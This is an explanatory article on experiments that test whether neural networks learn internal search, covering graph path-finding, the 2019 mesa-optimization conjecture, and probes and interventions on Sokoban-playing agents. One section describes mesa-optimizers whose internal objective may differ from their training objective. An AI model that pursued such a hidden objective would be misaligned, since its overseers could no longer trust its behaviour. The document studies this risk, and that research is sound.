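# Experiments on when neural networks learn to search

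## What learned search is and how an experiment can test for it

Learned search is a search procedure that a neural network acquires through training and carries out within its own computation. In a conventional chess engine, engineers write the search procedure and can read it in the source code. Training a neural network instead adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until most outputs are right, so researchers have to find out afterwards what procedure the weights contain. Several groups have therefore trained networks on puzzles, games and path-finding problems, varied the training conditions, and tested whether the networks had learned to search.

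Here, search means computation that generates possible future steps or states, checks them against a goal, and uses the results to choose an action. A heuristic is a rule that picks an action from surface features of the problem without examining its consequences. In chess, for example, a fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, is often a good move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) points out that a network could learn to favour forks purely because of how the pieces are arranged. It could instead search, by working through the opponent's possible replies. The boundary between search and heuristics isn't sharp. In their plan for maze experiments, *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (2023), tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues placed some of their hypotheses on a continuum between the two. They expected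 that a network that did search would use heuristics to reduce the computation needed.

### One graph, two ways to solve it

Path-finding shows the difference in its simplest form. A directed graph is a set of nodes joined by one-way edges. The network receives the list of edges, a start node and a goal node, and must output the next node on a path from start to goal.

Let the nodes be A to H, with A the start and H the goal. Edges lead from A to B and to C, from B to D, and from C to E. In the training graph, edges also lead from D to H and from E to F, which is a dead end, and a spare edge leads from G to C. The right answer is B.

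A search can expand outward from the start. B and C are one step from A, D and E are two steps away, and H and F are three. H is the goal and the route to it goes through B, so the answer is B. Depth-first search, which Ma and Sojoudi (2026) analyse in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, follows one branch to its end and backs up if the branch fails. It may reach F first, but it then backs up and finds the same answer.

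Now take the rule "choose the neighbour with fewer incoming edges". B has one incoming edge and C has two, so the rule also gives B, without using D, E, F or H at all. If the program that generates the training graphs happens to attach its spare edges to wrong branches, the rule is right every time. Training scores only the answers, and on these graphs the rule and the search earn identical scores. It takes a changed graph to separate them:

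| Graph | Edges besides A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E | Edges into B and C | Rule picks | Search picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training graph | D→H, E→F, G→C | 1 and 2 | B (right) | B (right) |
| Spare edge moved | D→H, E→F, G→B | 2 and 1 | C (wrong) | B (right) |
| Far ends swapped | D→F, E→H, G→C | 1 and 2 | B (wrong) | C (right) |

No edge leads into G, so moving G's edge doesn't change any route from A. This flips the rule's answer but not the correct one. Swapping the far ends flips only the correct answer.

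Cues of this kind turn up in training data even when researchers try to keep them out. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, tried to generate graphs without usable surface features, but the neighbour of the start that led to the right answer still tended to have fewer incoming and more outgoing edges than the start's other neighbours. They then built matched pairs of graphs that reverse the cue. Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, added extra nodes and edges to their graphs because otherwise the start would have been the only node with no incoming edge and every other node would have had exactly one. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) controls for cues more strictly by placing the two candidate answers at the same position in two identically shaped pieces of graph, so that they match in depth and number of edges and differ only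 in their connection to the start.

How far a search has to reach is the problem's lookahead: the number of steps ahead that one must examine before the correct first step is determined. Studies count it in their own ways. For graphs, Saparov and colleagues use

L = min{ |P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ| },

where P is the path from start to goal and the Sᵢ are the other paths out of the start, sharing nothing else with P. The minimum is there because two things can settle the choice: reaching the goal, or seeing every wrong branch run out. In the training graph above both branches are three edges long, so L = 3. Delete the edge from C to E and L drops to 1, although the goal is as far away as before.

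### The networks and how they learn

A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, reads its input as a sequence of tokens, such as words, graph nodes or chessboard squares, and passes them through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets each position gather information from other positions, in proportions that depend on what those positions contain. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and the numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. A language model produces one token, appends it to the text and runs again, so it can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Latent planning is multi-step planning that happens in the activations instead of in written text. The number of layers limits how much of it can happen in one forward pass.

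A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly and carries an internal state from one round to the next. This lets it represent a loop easily, and researchers can run extra rounds, called thinking steps, before the network has to act.

Either kind of network can learn from examples labelled with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the network acts in an environment such as a game and receives numerical rewards instead of labels. Training adjusts the weights to increase the expected total reward.

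### A conjecture about when search appears

The best-known argument about which conditions should produce search comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. This definition depends on what happens inside the system rather than on its behaviour, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer even though it keeps water in the bottle. Training is an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, they call that network a mesa-optimizer. They saw a safety risk in mesa-optimizers because the objective inside the network might differ from the one used in training.

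Training can do the work of finding good actions in advance and store the result as heuristics, or it can build a network that does the work afresh on each problem. For tic-tac-toe, stored rules are enough. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the balance tips as problems become more varied, and they give a toy model. Suppose there are N kinds of problem, each needing a completely different policy. Let P be the total optimization effort that training can spend, x the effort the network itself applies to each problem when it runs, and f(x) the cost to training of building a network capable of that. What remains after paying f(x) has to be spread over all N kinds, so training favours

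x* = argmaxₓ [ (P − f(x))/N + x ], subject to f(x) ≤ P.

As an invented example, let P be 1,000 units, and let a search that supplies 20 units per problem take 600 units to build. With 10 kinds of problem, heuristics alone supply 1,000/10 = 100 units each, while search supplies 400/10 + 20 = 60, so heuristics do better. With 1,000 kinds, heuristics supply 1 unit each and search supplies 20.4. The crossover is at N = 600/20 = 30 and doesn't depend on P, provided P is at least 600. Under this model, once there is enough training to build the search, more training on the same few problems should never turn a heuristic network into a searching one.

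The weak point is the assumption that every kind of problem needs its own policy. Training has to learn the rule about incoming edges only once, and the rule then works on every graph from the same generator, whether there are thirty or thirty million, so the training effort spent on it is not divided by N. The number of training problems may therefore matter less than whether any easily learned rule covers most of them, which depends on their mix. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model relies on many questionable simplifying assumptions and that N is somewhat vague.

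They add that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a short search procedure can replace a very long list of memorised moves. In principle, this could happen even with a single maze, if the maze is long enough. They also expect memory that persists between rounds, as in a recurrent network, to help search, and a penalty on computing time to hinder it. Gradient-based training improves a network in small steps, so it may never arrive at a search procedure that helps only once most of it is in place.

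In 2019 they offered no experiment. They thought mesa-optimization would mostly occur in systems more advanced than those of the time, and that without a precise definition of "optimizer", and with limited means of looking inside networks, it would be hard to say whether a given model was one. Their argument does, however, translate into conditions that an experimenter can set:

| Condition | How an experimenter varies it | What the 2019 argument implies |
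|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | Train on ten, a thousand or a million different mazes or graphs | More tasks favour search |
| Mix of tasks | Add or remove cues that let one rule serve many tasks | Search gains as shared cues disappear |
| Lookahead | Generate problems that need one step, five or twenty | Branching problems favour search; the formula has no term for lookahead |
| Reward | Pay for each bit of progress, or only for reaching the goal | The formula leaves this open |
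| Depth | Add layers, or rounds of a recurrent network | More time to compute favours search |
| Width | Enlarge each layer | Unclear: extra capacity brings more algorithms within range, scarce capacity forces compression |
| Training compute | Train for longer | A minimum to pay for search, then no further effect |

Ma and Sojoudi also analyze the role of depth mathematically. For every k of three or more, they construct a k-layer transformer that searches with a horizon of 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 3 steps for four layers and 33 for eight. This proves that suitable weights exist, but their proof that training finds weights that search covers only two layers and carefully chosen training data.

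An experimenter can measure a network's accuracy on new problems like those it was trained on, its accuracy on changed or harder problems, and when in training either one rises. Training runs with identical set-ups can end differently if their seeds, or random starting points, differ, so the experimenter can also measure the share of seeds that succeed. An experimenter can't tell from these outcomes alone what procedure produced the answers.

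### Why the tasks are small

Unlike answering arbitrary questions put to a chatbot, path-finding has known correct procedures, which researchers can look for in a network's weights. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) give two further reasons for studying the task of deciding whether two nodes are connected. First, theory shows that a transformer with enough layers can compute the answer, so a failure does not necessarily mean that the task was impossible for the architecture. Second, simple heuristics that count edges do well on typical random graphs but fail on specially chosen ones.

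Small tasks also provide unlimited training data. Saparov and colleagues generated new graphs throughout training and removed any that matched a test problem, so a shortage of examples could not explain a network's failure. They could also set the difficulty exactly. Graphs drawn at random nearly always have a lookahead of one or two, so the researchers wrote a generator that takes the lookahead L as an input and used it to make every lookahead equally common.

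Chess is a compromise. It is much richer than a graph puzzle, yet people know what reasoning ahead in chess looks like.

### Five kinds of evidence

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful standard for the evidence by defining a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Experimenters can test for this in five ways.

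The most common test is the out-of-distribution test, which uses problems of a kind, size or depth absent from the training distribution. The training distribution is the mix of problems, with their frequencies, from which the training examples come. The lower two rows of the graph table are tests of this kind. Ye and colleagues report transformers that were nearly perfect on random graphs but nearly always wrong on graphs made of two separate chains. Passing such a test is harder to interpret than failing it, since *MINAR* (2026) documents a shortcut that even a large out-of-distribution test did not expose.

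A second sign of search is that extra computation improves the results. A stored rule produces its answer once the edges are counted, so further rounds don't help. A search that expands one step per round reaches only D and E after two rounds and needs a third to find H. If a recurrent network solves more hard problems when given more rounds of computation, that fits search better than a fixed rule.

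The other three methods use the network's internals. A probe is a small classifier trained to read specific information from a network's activations; Belinkov (2021) reviews the technique in *Probing Classifiers*. In the example, a researcher would run the network on thousands of graphs, record the activations, and train a probe to predict whether the goal is reachable from B. The probe is usually linear, meaning it only takes weighted sums of the activations, so it has little capacity to solve the problem itself. As a control, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw input. Only the amount by which the probe on the activations outperforms this control counts as evidence that the network computed the information. Even then, the network may not use it.

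A causal intervention tests whether the network uses the information in an activation. The researcher changes the activation and observes whether behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists zero, an average and random noise among the possible replacements. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) concentrates on replacing the activation with its value from a run on a different input. In the graph table, a suitable pair of inputs is the training graph, where the answer is B, and the graph with the far ends swapped, where the answer is C. The researcher runs the network on both, then repeats the run on the training graph with the activation at one place replaced by the one from the swapped graph. If the output changes from B to C, that place carried information about what lies beyond D and E, and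 the choice depended on it. A network that only counts edges into B and C should not react, because those counts are the same in both graphs. Cheng and Zhang use this type of swap and vary its distance from the start to see at which step of the computation each distance begins to matter.

The most demanding kind of evidence is a reconstruction of the algorithm, which describes the whole procedure from input to answer and can be checked against the network case by case. Saparov and colleagues alter each attention operation in turn and keep those that noticeably affect the answer. They then work out which parts of the input each of these operations depends on, and join the operations into a diagram of how information reached the output. To test for a specific search algorithm, they count the share of test graphs on which the diagram contains the steps it requires. They run the same analysis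 on an untrained network, where they should find nothing.

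## Sokoban agents that behave as if they plan

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), published the same year as Hubinger and colleagues' conjecture, describes game-playing agents that behaved much like planners. The researchers, at the AI company DeepMind, trained the agents by reinforcement learning, mainly on the puzzle game Sokoban, without building in a simulator of the game or a search procedure.

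"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" (Guez et al., 2019) judges planning by behaviour. It argues that an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data, and do better when it has more time to think. Guez and colleagues chose this approach partly because they doubted that a definition should exclude a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly. However, an agent can meet all three criteria without searching.

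### The puzzle and its rewards

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor. The player moves one square at a time and has to push every box onto a target. A box moves only if the square beyond it is free, and the player can't pull boxes. A box in a corner can't be moved again, so if the corner isn't a target, the level is lost.

A simple rule against pushing a box into a corner without a target prevents that mistake. Other mistakes depend on the order of moves. Pushing a box onto a target can block the only corridor to another target, and a player can't detect this by checking only the squares next to the box. As *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) notes, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every level in time that grows only moderately with the size of the board. A conventional program can still search a small board. Guez and colleagues used 10×10 boards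 with an outer ring of wall and four boxes. The boxes and player can be arranged on the 64 squares inside the wall in at most about 38 million ways.

The agent received 10 points for solving a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.01 for every step, with a limit of 120 steps. Solving a four-box level in 30 steps earns 4 + 10 − 0.3 = 13.7 points. Placing three boxes and getting the last one stuck earns 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 points over the full 120 steps. The box rewards let the agent learn before it has solved a level, but they also encourage greedy play. Training discounted future rewards by 3% per step, so a finishing bonus more than about 75 steps away is worth less than one box placed immediately.

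### How the agent works

Guez and colleagues call their design DRC(D,N), for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with a memory that it can selectively overwrite. At each update it computes

c_new = f · c_old + u · g and h = o · tanh(c_new),

where c is the memory, g is the proposed new content and h is the output. The gates f, u and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much to keep, write and pass on. The network computes the gates and g from its current input and its previous output. In a convolutional LSTM, or ConvLSTM, every square of the board has its own memory, and the same small set of weights updates each square from its 3×3 neighbourhood. Whatever the network learns about boxes in one part of the board therefore applies everywhere else.

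For each move, the agent goes through these steps:

1. An encoder turns the picture of the board into a 10×10 grid with 32 numbers per square.
2. The lowest ConvLSTM layer reads this grid, its own memory and the latest output of the top layer, and updates its memory.
3. The other layers do the same in turn, each reading the output of the layer below. The stack has D layers, each with its own weights.
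4. The whole stack runs N times on the same picture, with the same weights each time.
5. A final stage turns the result into a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward.

The memory then carries over to the next move. For N = 3, the update is s_new = F(F(F(s_old, i), i), i), where i is the encoded picture, s is the memory of all layers, and F is one run of the stack.

DRC(3,3) performs nine layer updates per move. Each update passes information between neighbouring squares, so information can travel nine squares before the agent acts. A shortcut also sends board-wide summaries to every square. None of this requires the network to predict the next board or compare possible moves. Training makes a move more probable when the rewards that followed it exceeded the agent's estimate, and less probable when they fell short. Still, the design suits the task because it preserves the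 board's layout and lets the network repeat a computation.

### What the difficulty levels measure

The researchers generated 900,000 training levels, which they call unfiltered, and tested on others from the same generator. To find harder levels, they trained a DRC(1,1) and erased its memory before every move. This network solved around 95% of the unfiltered levels. The medium set contains newly generated levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts. The hard set contains 3,332 levels that a DRC(3,3) trained on unfiltered and medium levels also failed to solve in ten attempts.

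A single layer, run once per move with no memory of earlier moves, can solve roughly 19 in 20 unfiltered levels. Such a network has little capacity to work through a long sequence of moves, so a high score on these levels is weak evidence of planning. The medium levels are more informative, although the filter shows only that one particular network failed on them.

Guez and colleagues ran many comparisons, and some isolate their cause much better than others:

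| Comparison | What changes | What changes along with it |
|---|---|---|
| 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 training levels | Variety of levels | How often each level recurs in training |
| Extra steps before the first move | Computation at test time | Nothing; the weights are the same |
| Four to seven boxes at test time | The levels | Nothing in the network |
| DRC(1,9) and DRC(1,1) | Runs per move | Computing cost, but not the number of weights |
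| DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1) | How nine updates divide into layers and repeats | Number of weights |
| DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) | Layers and repeats together | About 300,000 weights and three times the computation |
| DRC and other architectures | The whole design | Memory, size, depth and tuning |

### New levels and extra boxes

After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the unfiltered test levels. A large set of good heuristics would also do well on them, because the test levels come from the same generator as the training levels and the same local patterns recur.

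When the researchers trained on medium levels instead, DRC(3,3) solved 91.5% of the medium test levels after a billion steps, and DRC(9,1) solved 94%. DRC(9,1) also solved 80% of the hard levels in under 48 minutes of total evaluation time. For comparison, Levin Tree Search, a conventional search program, solved 94% of the hard levels in ten hours, using a DRC(1,1) to suggest moves. The rules that suffice for unfiltered levels can't easily explain the medium and hard results. But the networks may have learned better rules, since they had trained on medium levels and the memoryless network used for filtering had not.

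The test with extra boxes changes the problem more, because networks trained on four boxes had to solve levels with up to seven on a board of the same size. With seven boxes, performance fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and by 18.5% for DRC(1,1). Rules that treat each box separately should carry over fairly well, but rules about how boxes obstruct each other should suffer, since seven boxes form 21 pairs, compared with 6 for four boxes. The small loss for DRC(3,3) therefore fits a general procedure better than rules tuned to four boxes. But good rules about pairs could also explain it, since they apply to any number of pairs.

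### Fewer training levels

To test learning from limited data, Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 unfiltered levels, then tested them on the same new levels. With 10,000 training levels, the share of levels solved was 6.5 percentage points lower in testing than in training for DRC(3,3), and 33.5 points lower for DRC(1,1). The larger network generalised better at every size of training set.

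Heuristics can also be learned from few levels. Each level contains many positions, and a ConvLSTM applies the same weights to every square, so even 10,000 levels provide many examples of a box near a wall. But the smaller network, DRC(1,1), has that advantage too, and its gap was five times as large. If the networks were mainly memorising, we would expect the larger one to overfit more. A reusable procedure would explain why it overfit less, since the larger network has more capacity to carry one out.

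Planning isn't the only explanation. Guez and colleagues point out that large networks often generalise surprisingly well in ordinary supervised learning, where planning isn't needed to explain the results. They saw the same advantage when they trained both networks to imitate an expert's moves instead of learning from reward. The smaller network's results are also in some doubt. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) retrained the agents independently, and their learning curves were compatible with the original ones for DRC(3,3) but not for DRC(1,1). Their set-up differed slightly, with a penalty of 0.1 points per step, ten times the original.

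Networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share even of those same levels, an effect the 2019 conjecture doesn't mention. In supervised learning, a smaller training set is normally easier to fit. Guez and colleagues suspect that a large set provides a natural curriculum, with enough easy levels for the agent to succeed early and progress to harder ones. An agent that never solves a level by chance has no example of success to learn from. More levels may therefore help search by making memorisation less useful, or help any strategy by making rewards easier to find, and solve rates don't distinguish between these explanations. Three set sizes are also too few to locate a threshold. Other experimenters have looked for one by varying the number of tasks more finely.

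The pattern was similar in Boxworld, a game in which the agent collects coloured keys to open boxes that hold more keys. Using a key on the wrong box can make the goal unreachable. As the training set shrank from about 22,000 levels to 5,000 and then 800, the larger network's performance on new levels again fell less.

### Extra time to think

The third criterion gives the clearest comparison, because the trained network stays the same. Guez and colleagues took networks trained on unfiltered levels and disabled their actions for up to ten steps at the start of each level, so the board stayed still while the networks kept updating their memory. Performance on medium levels improved by about 5% across five networks tested on the same 5,000 levels. An LSTM without the convolutional layout did not improve.

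Taufeeque and colleagues found nearly the same effect in their own DRC(3,3). Six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, with a slight decline beyond 16 steps. The benefit was larger on levels with longer optimal solutions. In one level, the agent without thinking steps moved the boxes in an order that blocked one of them from its target. With six thinking steps, it chose a different order and solved the level.

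A rule that gives an answer directly from the board can't explain this gain, but a rule that takes several rounds to evaluate could. For example, the best move may depend on whether the player can walk around to the far side of a box. The network could work this out by marking the squares next to the player as reachable, then their neighbours, and so on. More rounds would make the map of reachable squares more complete and improve the next move, without the network ever comparing two sequences of pushes. The gain shows that the agent improves its answer through repeated computation, which could be search or another procedure.

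Taufeeque and colleagues also checked whether the agent needed more thinking steps on the levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions. They found little correlation. This is evidence against the agent closely copying A*, though it might use a search with different heuristics, which could make different levels hard.

### Layers and repeats

Varying D and N tests whether the agents need more layers, more repetition or both. Three of the designs perform nine layer updates per move, so they do a similar amount of sequential computation: DRC(3,3) repeats three layers three times, DRC(9,1) runs nine layers once, and DRC(1,9) repeats one layer nine times. On unfiltered levels, DRC(9,1) learned more slowly at first but ended up close to DRC(3,3), while DRC(1,9) did less well. On medium levels, DRC(9,1) finished ahead.

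This doesn't fit the simple idea that more looping produces more search. Separate layers can compute different things, and DRC(9,1) still has a loop because its memory carries over from move to move. DRC(1,9) also does more than react. Bush and colleagues found that such an agent could solve unseen levels and performed better with extra computation at test time.

Guez and colleagues also removed or simplified parts of DRC(3,3). Without the board-wide shortcut, the network learned more slowly but reached the same performance. Without the connection from the top layer back to the bottom, results varied more between runs and final performance was slightly lower. A simpler gated memory with half as many weights performed almost as well as the ConvLSTM, but a version without gates was unstable. Performance therefore depends much more on a memory that the network can update reliably than on the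 exact connections between layers.

### Networks built for planning, and other games

Several of the competing networks had planning machinery built in. I2A learns a simulator of the game and imagines sequences of moves with it. ATreeC arranges its computation as a tree of possible actions. A value iteration network, or VIN, repeatedly passes estimates of future reward between neighbouring squares. Guez and colleagues also tested a plain convolutional network (CNN) and a residual network (ResNet), a deep design in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. Neither has any memory between moves. The figures are the percentages of unfiltered test levels solved:

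| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet | 14 | 96 |
| CNN | 25 | 92 |
| I2A, imagining 15 steps | 21 | 84 |
| LSTM(3,3) without board layout | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC | 1 | 57 |
| VIN | 12 | 56 |

The networks designed to plan did worse than a plain CNN, which is good evidence that their particular planning structures aren't necessary for playing Sokoban well. This doesn't show that DRC(3,3) had learned to plan better than those networks, because the networks differ in too many ways, including how well each suits the training method. I2A, for example, had solved 90% of levels in its original study, where it trained on freshly generated levels with a simulator prepared in advance.

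The ResNet comes closest to DRC's performance, and longer training narrows the gap. In the runs by Taufeeque and colleagues, it solved 87.8% of unfiltered test levels after 100 million steps, against 95.4% for DRC(3,3). After two billion steps, the figures were 97.9% and 99.3%. On medium levels, which neither network had trained on, the ResNet solved 18.6% against DRC's 47.9% at the earlier stage, and 59.4% against 76.6% at the later one. A network without memory can thus solve most levels, but DRC keeps a clear lead on harder ones. Guez and colleagues list about 53 million weights for the ResNet and 2 million for DRC(3,3), but Taufeeque and colleagues counted 3.1 million and 1.3 million in their versions. The original researchers confirmed to them that some of the published counts were typographical errors, so one can't conclude much from the listed sizes.

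In other games, the value of built-in planning depended on how well it matched the task. In Gridworld, where the agent only has to walk around obstacles to a goal, the VIN solved 80% of 32×32 levels after a million steps, compared with 30% for DRC(3,3) and 3% for a CNN. By ten million steps, DRC(3,3) had reached 99%, the VIN 97% and the CNN 90%. In Boxworld, DRC(3,3) solved about 80% of levels after 200 million steps and the best ResNet about 50%, although several methods eventually came close to perfect. DRC(3,3) also learned faster and scored higher than the ResNets in MiniPacman, a small version of Pac-Man. It set the best published scores in three of five Atari games but clearly beat ordinary LSTMs in only two, and Guez and colleagues say they can't yet tell when the design helps in Atari games.

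### Isolating memory

None of these comparisons shows how much of DRC's advantage over a ResNet comes from memory. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, tested this more directly with two versions of a ConvLSTM agent, one that carries its state from move to move and one that starts afresh each time. Both run their layers only once per move. The researchers varied the number of layers and adjusted the width and the number of parallel modules so that the computation per move stayed roughly constant. After 50 million training steps, the agents solved these percentages of 1,000 unfiltered test levels, averaged over three seeds:

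| Layers | Small budget, state carried | Small budget, state reset | Large budget, state carried | Large budget, state reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0 | 3.2 | 96.2 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 91.9 | 30.5 | 98.5 | 52.9 |
| 4 | 92.7 | 59.6 | 98.7 | 78.5 |
| 8 | 86.1 | 74.6 | 95.7 | 92.0 |
| 16 | 79.0 | 73.2 | 88.6 | 93.0 |

With four layers and the small budget, the two versions also had the same width and number of modules, and carrying the state raised the solve rate from 59.6% to 92.7%. Agents that did not carry it needed many more layers. This is expected if the task takes many computations in sequence, which a network can either fit into one move or spread over several. With 16 layers and the large budget, however, the version without memory did better. Anokhin and colleagues suggest that deep recurrent networks may be harder to train. ConvLSTMs contain machinery for memory, which may give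 the version that carries its state an advantage, so the researchers repeated the test with a simpler design in which the two versions differ by a single connection. Again, the version with memory needed fewer layers.

Part of the gap may be unrelated to planning. In the test, each agent always took its most probable move. An agent without memory therefore makes the same move whenever it sees the same board, so once it returns to an earlier position, it repeats the same moves until time runs out. An agent with memory can break out of this loop even if its memory contains no plan.

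Loops might also help explain why the one-layer agents without memory solved under 5% of levels here, while the memoryless DRC(1,1) of Guez and colleagues solved about 95%. They gave that network ten attempts per level when filtering, which makes sense only if it picked its moves at random according to their probabilities, and random choices also break loops. The networks also differ in their final stages, where the DRC passes on the numbers for each square separately, whereas Anokhin and colleagues combine them across the board. No one has tested which difference matters most. To find out whether the carried state contains a plan, researchers have to examine it directly, as Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues did with probes and causal interventions.

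## Inside the Sokoban agents

When thinking time raises an agent's solve rate, something in its memory must be improving, but the solve rate isn't enough to identify it. Bush and colleagues looked for plans in the memory of a DRC(3,3) they had trained on unfiltered levels for 250 million moves. Their definition of planning has three conditions. They have strong evidence for two of them, that the agent forms plans and that these plans influence its actions. Their evidence for the third, that the agent evaluates its plans, is weaker and consists mostly of examples.

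### Reading the plan from the memory

A ConvLSTM has a separate memory for every square, so Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would be spread over the board, with each square's memory holding the part about that square. They tested for two concepts: the direction from which the agent will next enter a square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. For each concept, they labelled every square up, down, left, right or never. The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could only assign them after each level had ended.

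For each layer, the researchers trained a probe with only 160 weights to predict a square's label from the 32 numbers in that square's memory. Baseline probes received the square's raw contents instead. Most squares are labeled "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and gives all five labels equal weight.

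The probes on the memory did far better than the baselines. When the researchers gave the probes a 3×3 patch of squares, the baselines improved a lot, but the probes on the memory hardly improved. So the prediction for a square is stored in that square's own memory.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on the hard levels, using all three layers of their own DRC(3,3). The F1 score was 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions. The box probe could predict over 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

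The decoded directions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. They also contain mistakes, more often in the agent's own route than in the boxes' routes. Bush and colleagues think the agent mainly plans where the boxes should go and then adds its own movements where needed.

### How the plan grows

To watch plans form, Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels. The network runs its layers three times per step, so this gave it 15 extra runs, or ticks, and the researchers decoded the plan after each one. The macro F1 score rose over the 15 ticks in every layer, so the plan came to match the agent's later behaviour more closely while the board stayed the same.

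In levels built to make the process visible, arrows spread from the boxes towards the targets and from the targets back towards the boxes, then join up. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that works from the start and the goal at once. A conventional program extends one position at a time, but the DRC applies the same weights to all squares simultaneously and can extend several routes in a single tick, which is why Bush and colleagues describe the process as parallel.

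They also built levels that become unsolvable if the agent acts too soon. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a reward immediately but seals the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, and one, two and three steps when it was 6, 10 and 14 squares long. In the decoded plans, the agent's intended path grew backwards from the far box. Once the path reached the corridor's mouth, the plan no longer included pushing the near box first.

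The delay grows with distance, as it should if the network extends a route square by square. But the network could behave this way without comparing two complete solutions. A signal that spreads from the far box and blocks the push when it arrives would take just as long.

### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues then altered the agent's plan to test whether its behaviour would change to match. They built 25 levels in which the agent can take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 25 in which it can push a box along a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected these to make 200 levels of each type. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

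A trained probe has one vector of weights, w, for each label. Adding this vector to the memory g of a square, so that g_new = g + w, pushes the memory towards that label. The researchers added "never" along the short route at every step, and added a direction only at the start of the long route. An attempt succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they did the same with vectors from untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar length. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five probes:

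| Layer | Agent re-routing, trained probe | Agent re-routing, random probe | Box re-routing, trained probe | Box re-routing, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points for agent re-routing. Some arbitrary disturbances are evidently enough to make the agent avoid the short route. The most convincing contrast is box re-routing in layer 3, where the success rate was 80.6%, against 4.1% for random vectors. In the researchers' examples, the decoded plan also changed to a full long route, most of which the network had to fill in itself.

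Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, on ordinary hard levels instead of specially built ones. They made the smallest change to the activations that raised the probe's output for a chosen direction to a set value, then checked whether the agent's action changed to match. With the box-direction probe, this worked in 49.3% of cases. In many of the failures, the chosen direction called for a push that would have ruined the level. The success rate rose to 82.5% when a case counted as a success if any of the alternative directions worked without ruining the level. With the agent-direction probe, the intervention worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the looser criterion. Probes for which box the agent would move next, and which target it would fill next, did slightly worse than the agent-direction probe.

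Bush and colleagues, by contrast, had more success re-routing the agent than re-routing boxes. The levels probably explain much of the difference. In the levels where they re-routed the agent, its walking route is the only thing to decide. In an ordinary level, the box routes largely determine where the agent has to walk, so changing an arrow for the agent alone conflicts with the rest of the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that when they stopped intervening, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

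### Which levels gain, and pacing

Thinking time helps most where an early push can spoil the level. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that their agent solved with six thinking steps but not without them. Without thinking time, the agent placed its first box on a target about four steps too early. But extra time doesn't always help. It made the agent's solution to one level slower, and the agent solved another level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more.

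Even when it isn't made to wait, the agent also sometimes gains time by walking in a circle without touching a box, despite the penalty for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 of these cycles in medium levels, most starting within the first five steps. They suspected that training had rewarded the cycles because they let the plan develop before the agent makes a move it can't undo.

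The probes support this. On hard levels, the plan's F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the same point in levels where the agent wasn't pacing. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points otherwise. A poor plan has more room to improve, so this comparison isn't conclusive on its own. The interventions are stronger evidence. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with an equally long pause, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

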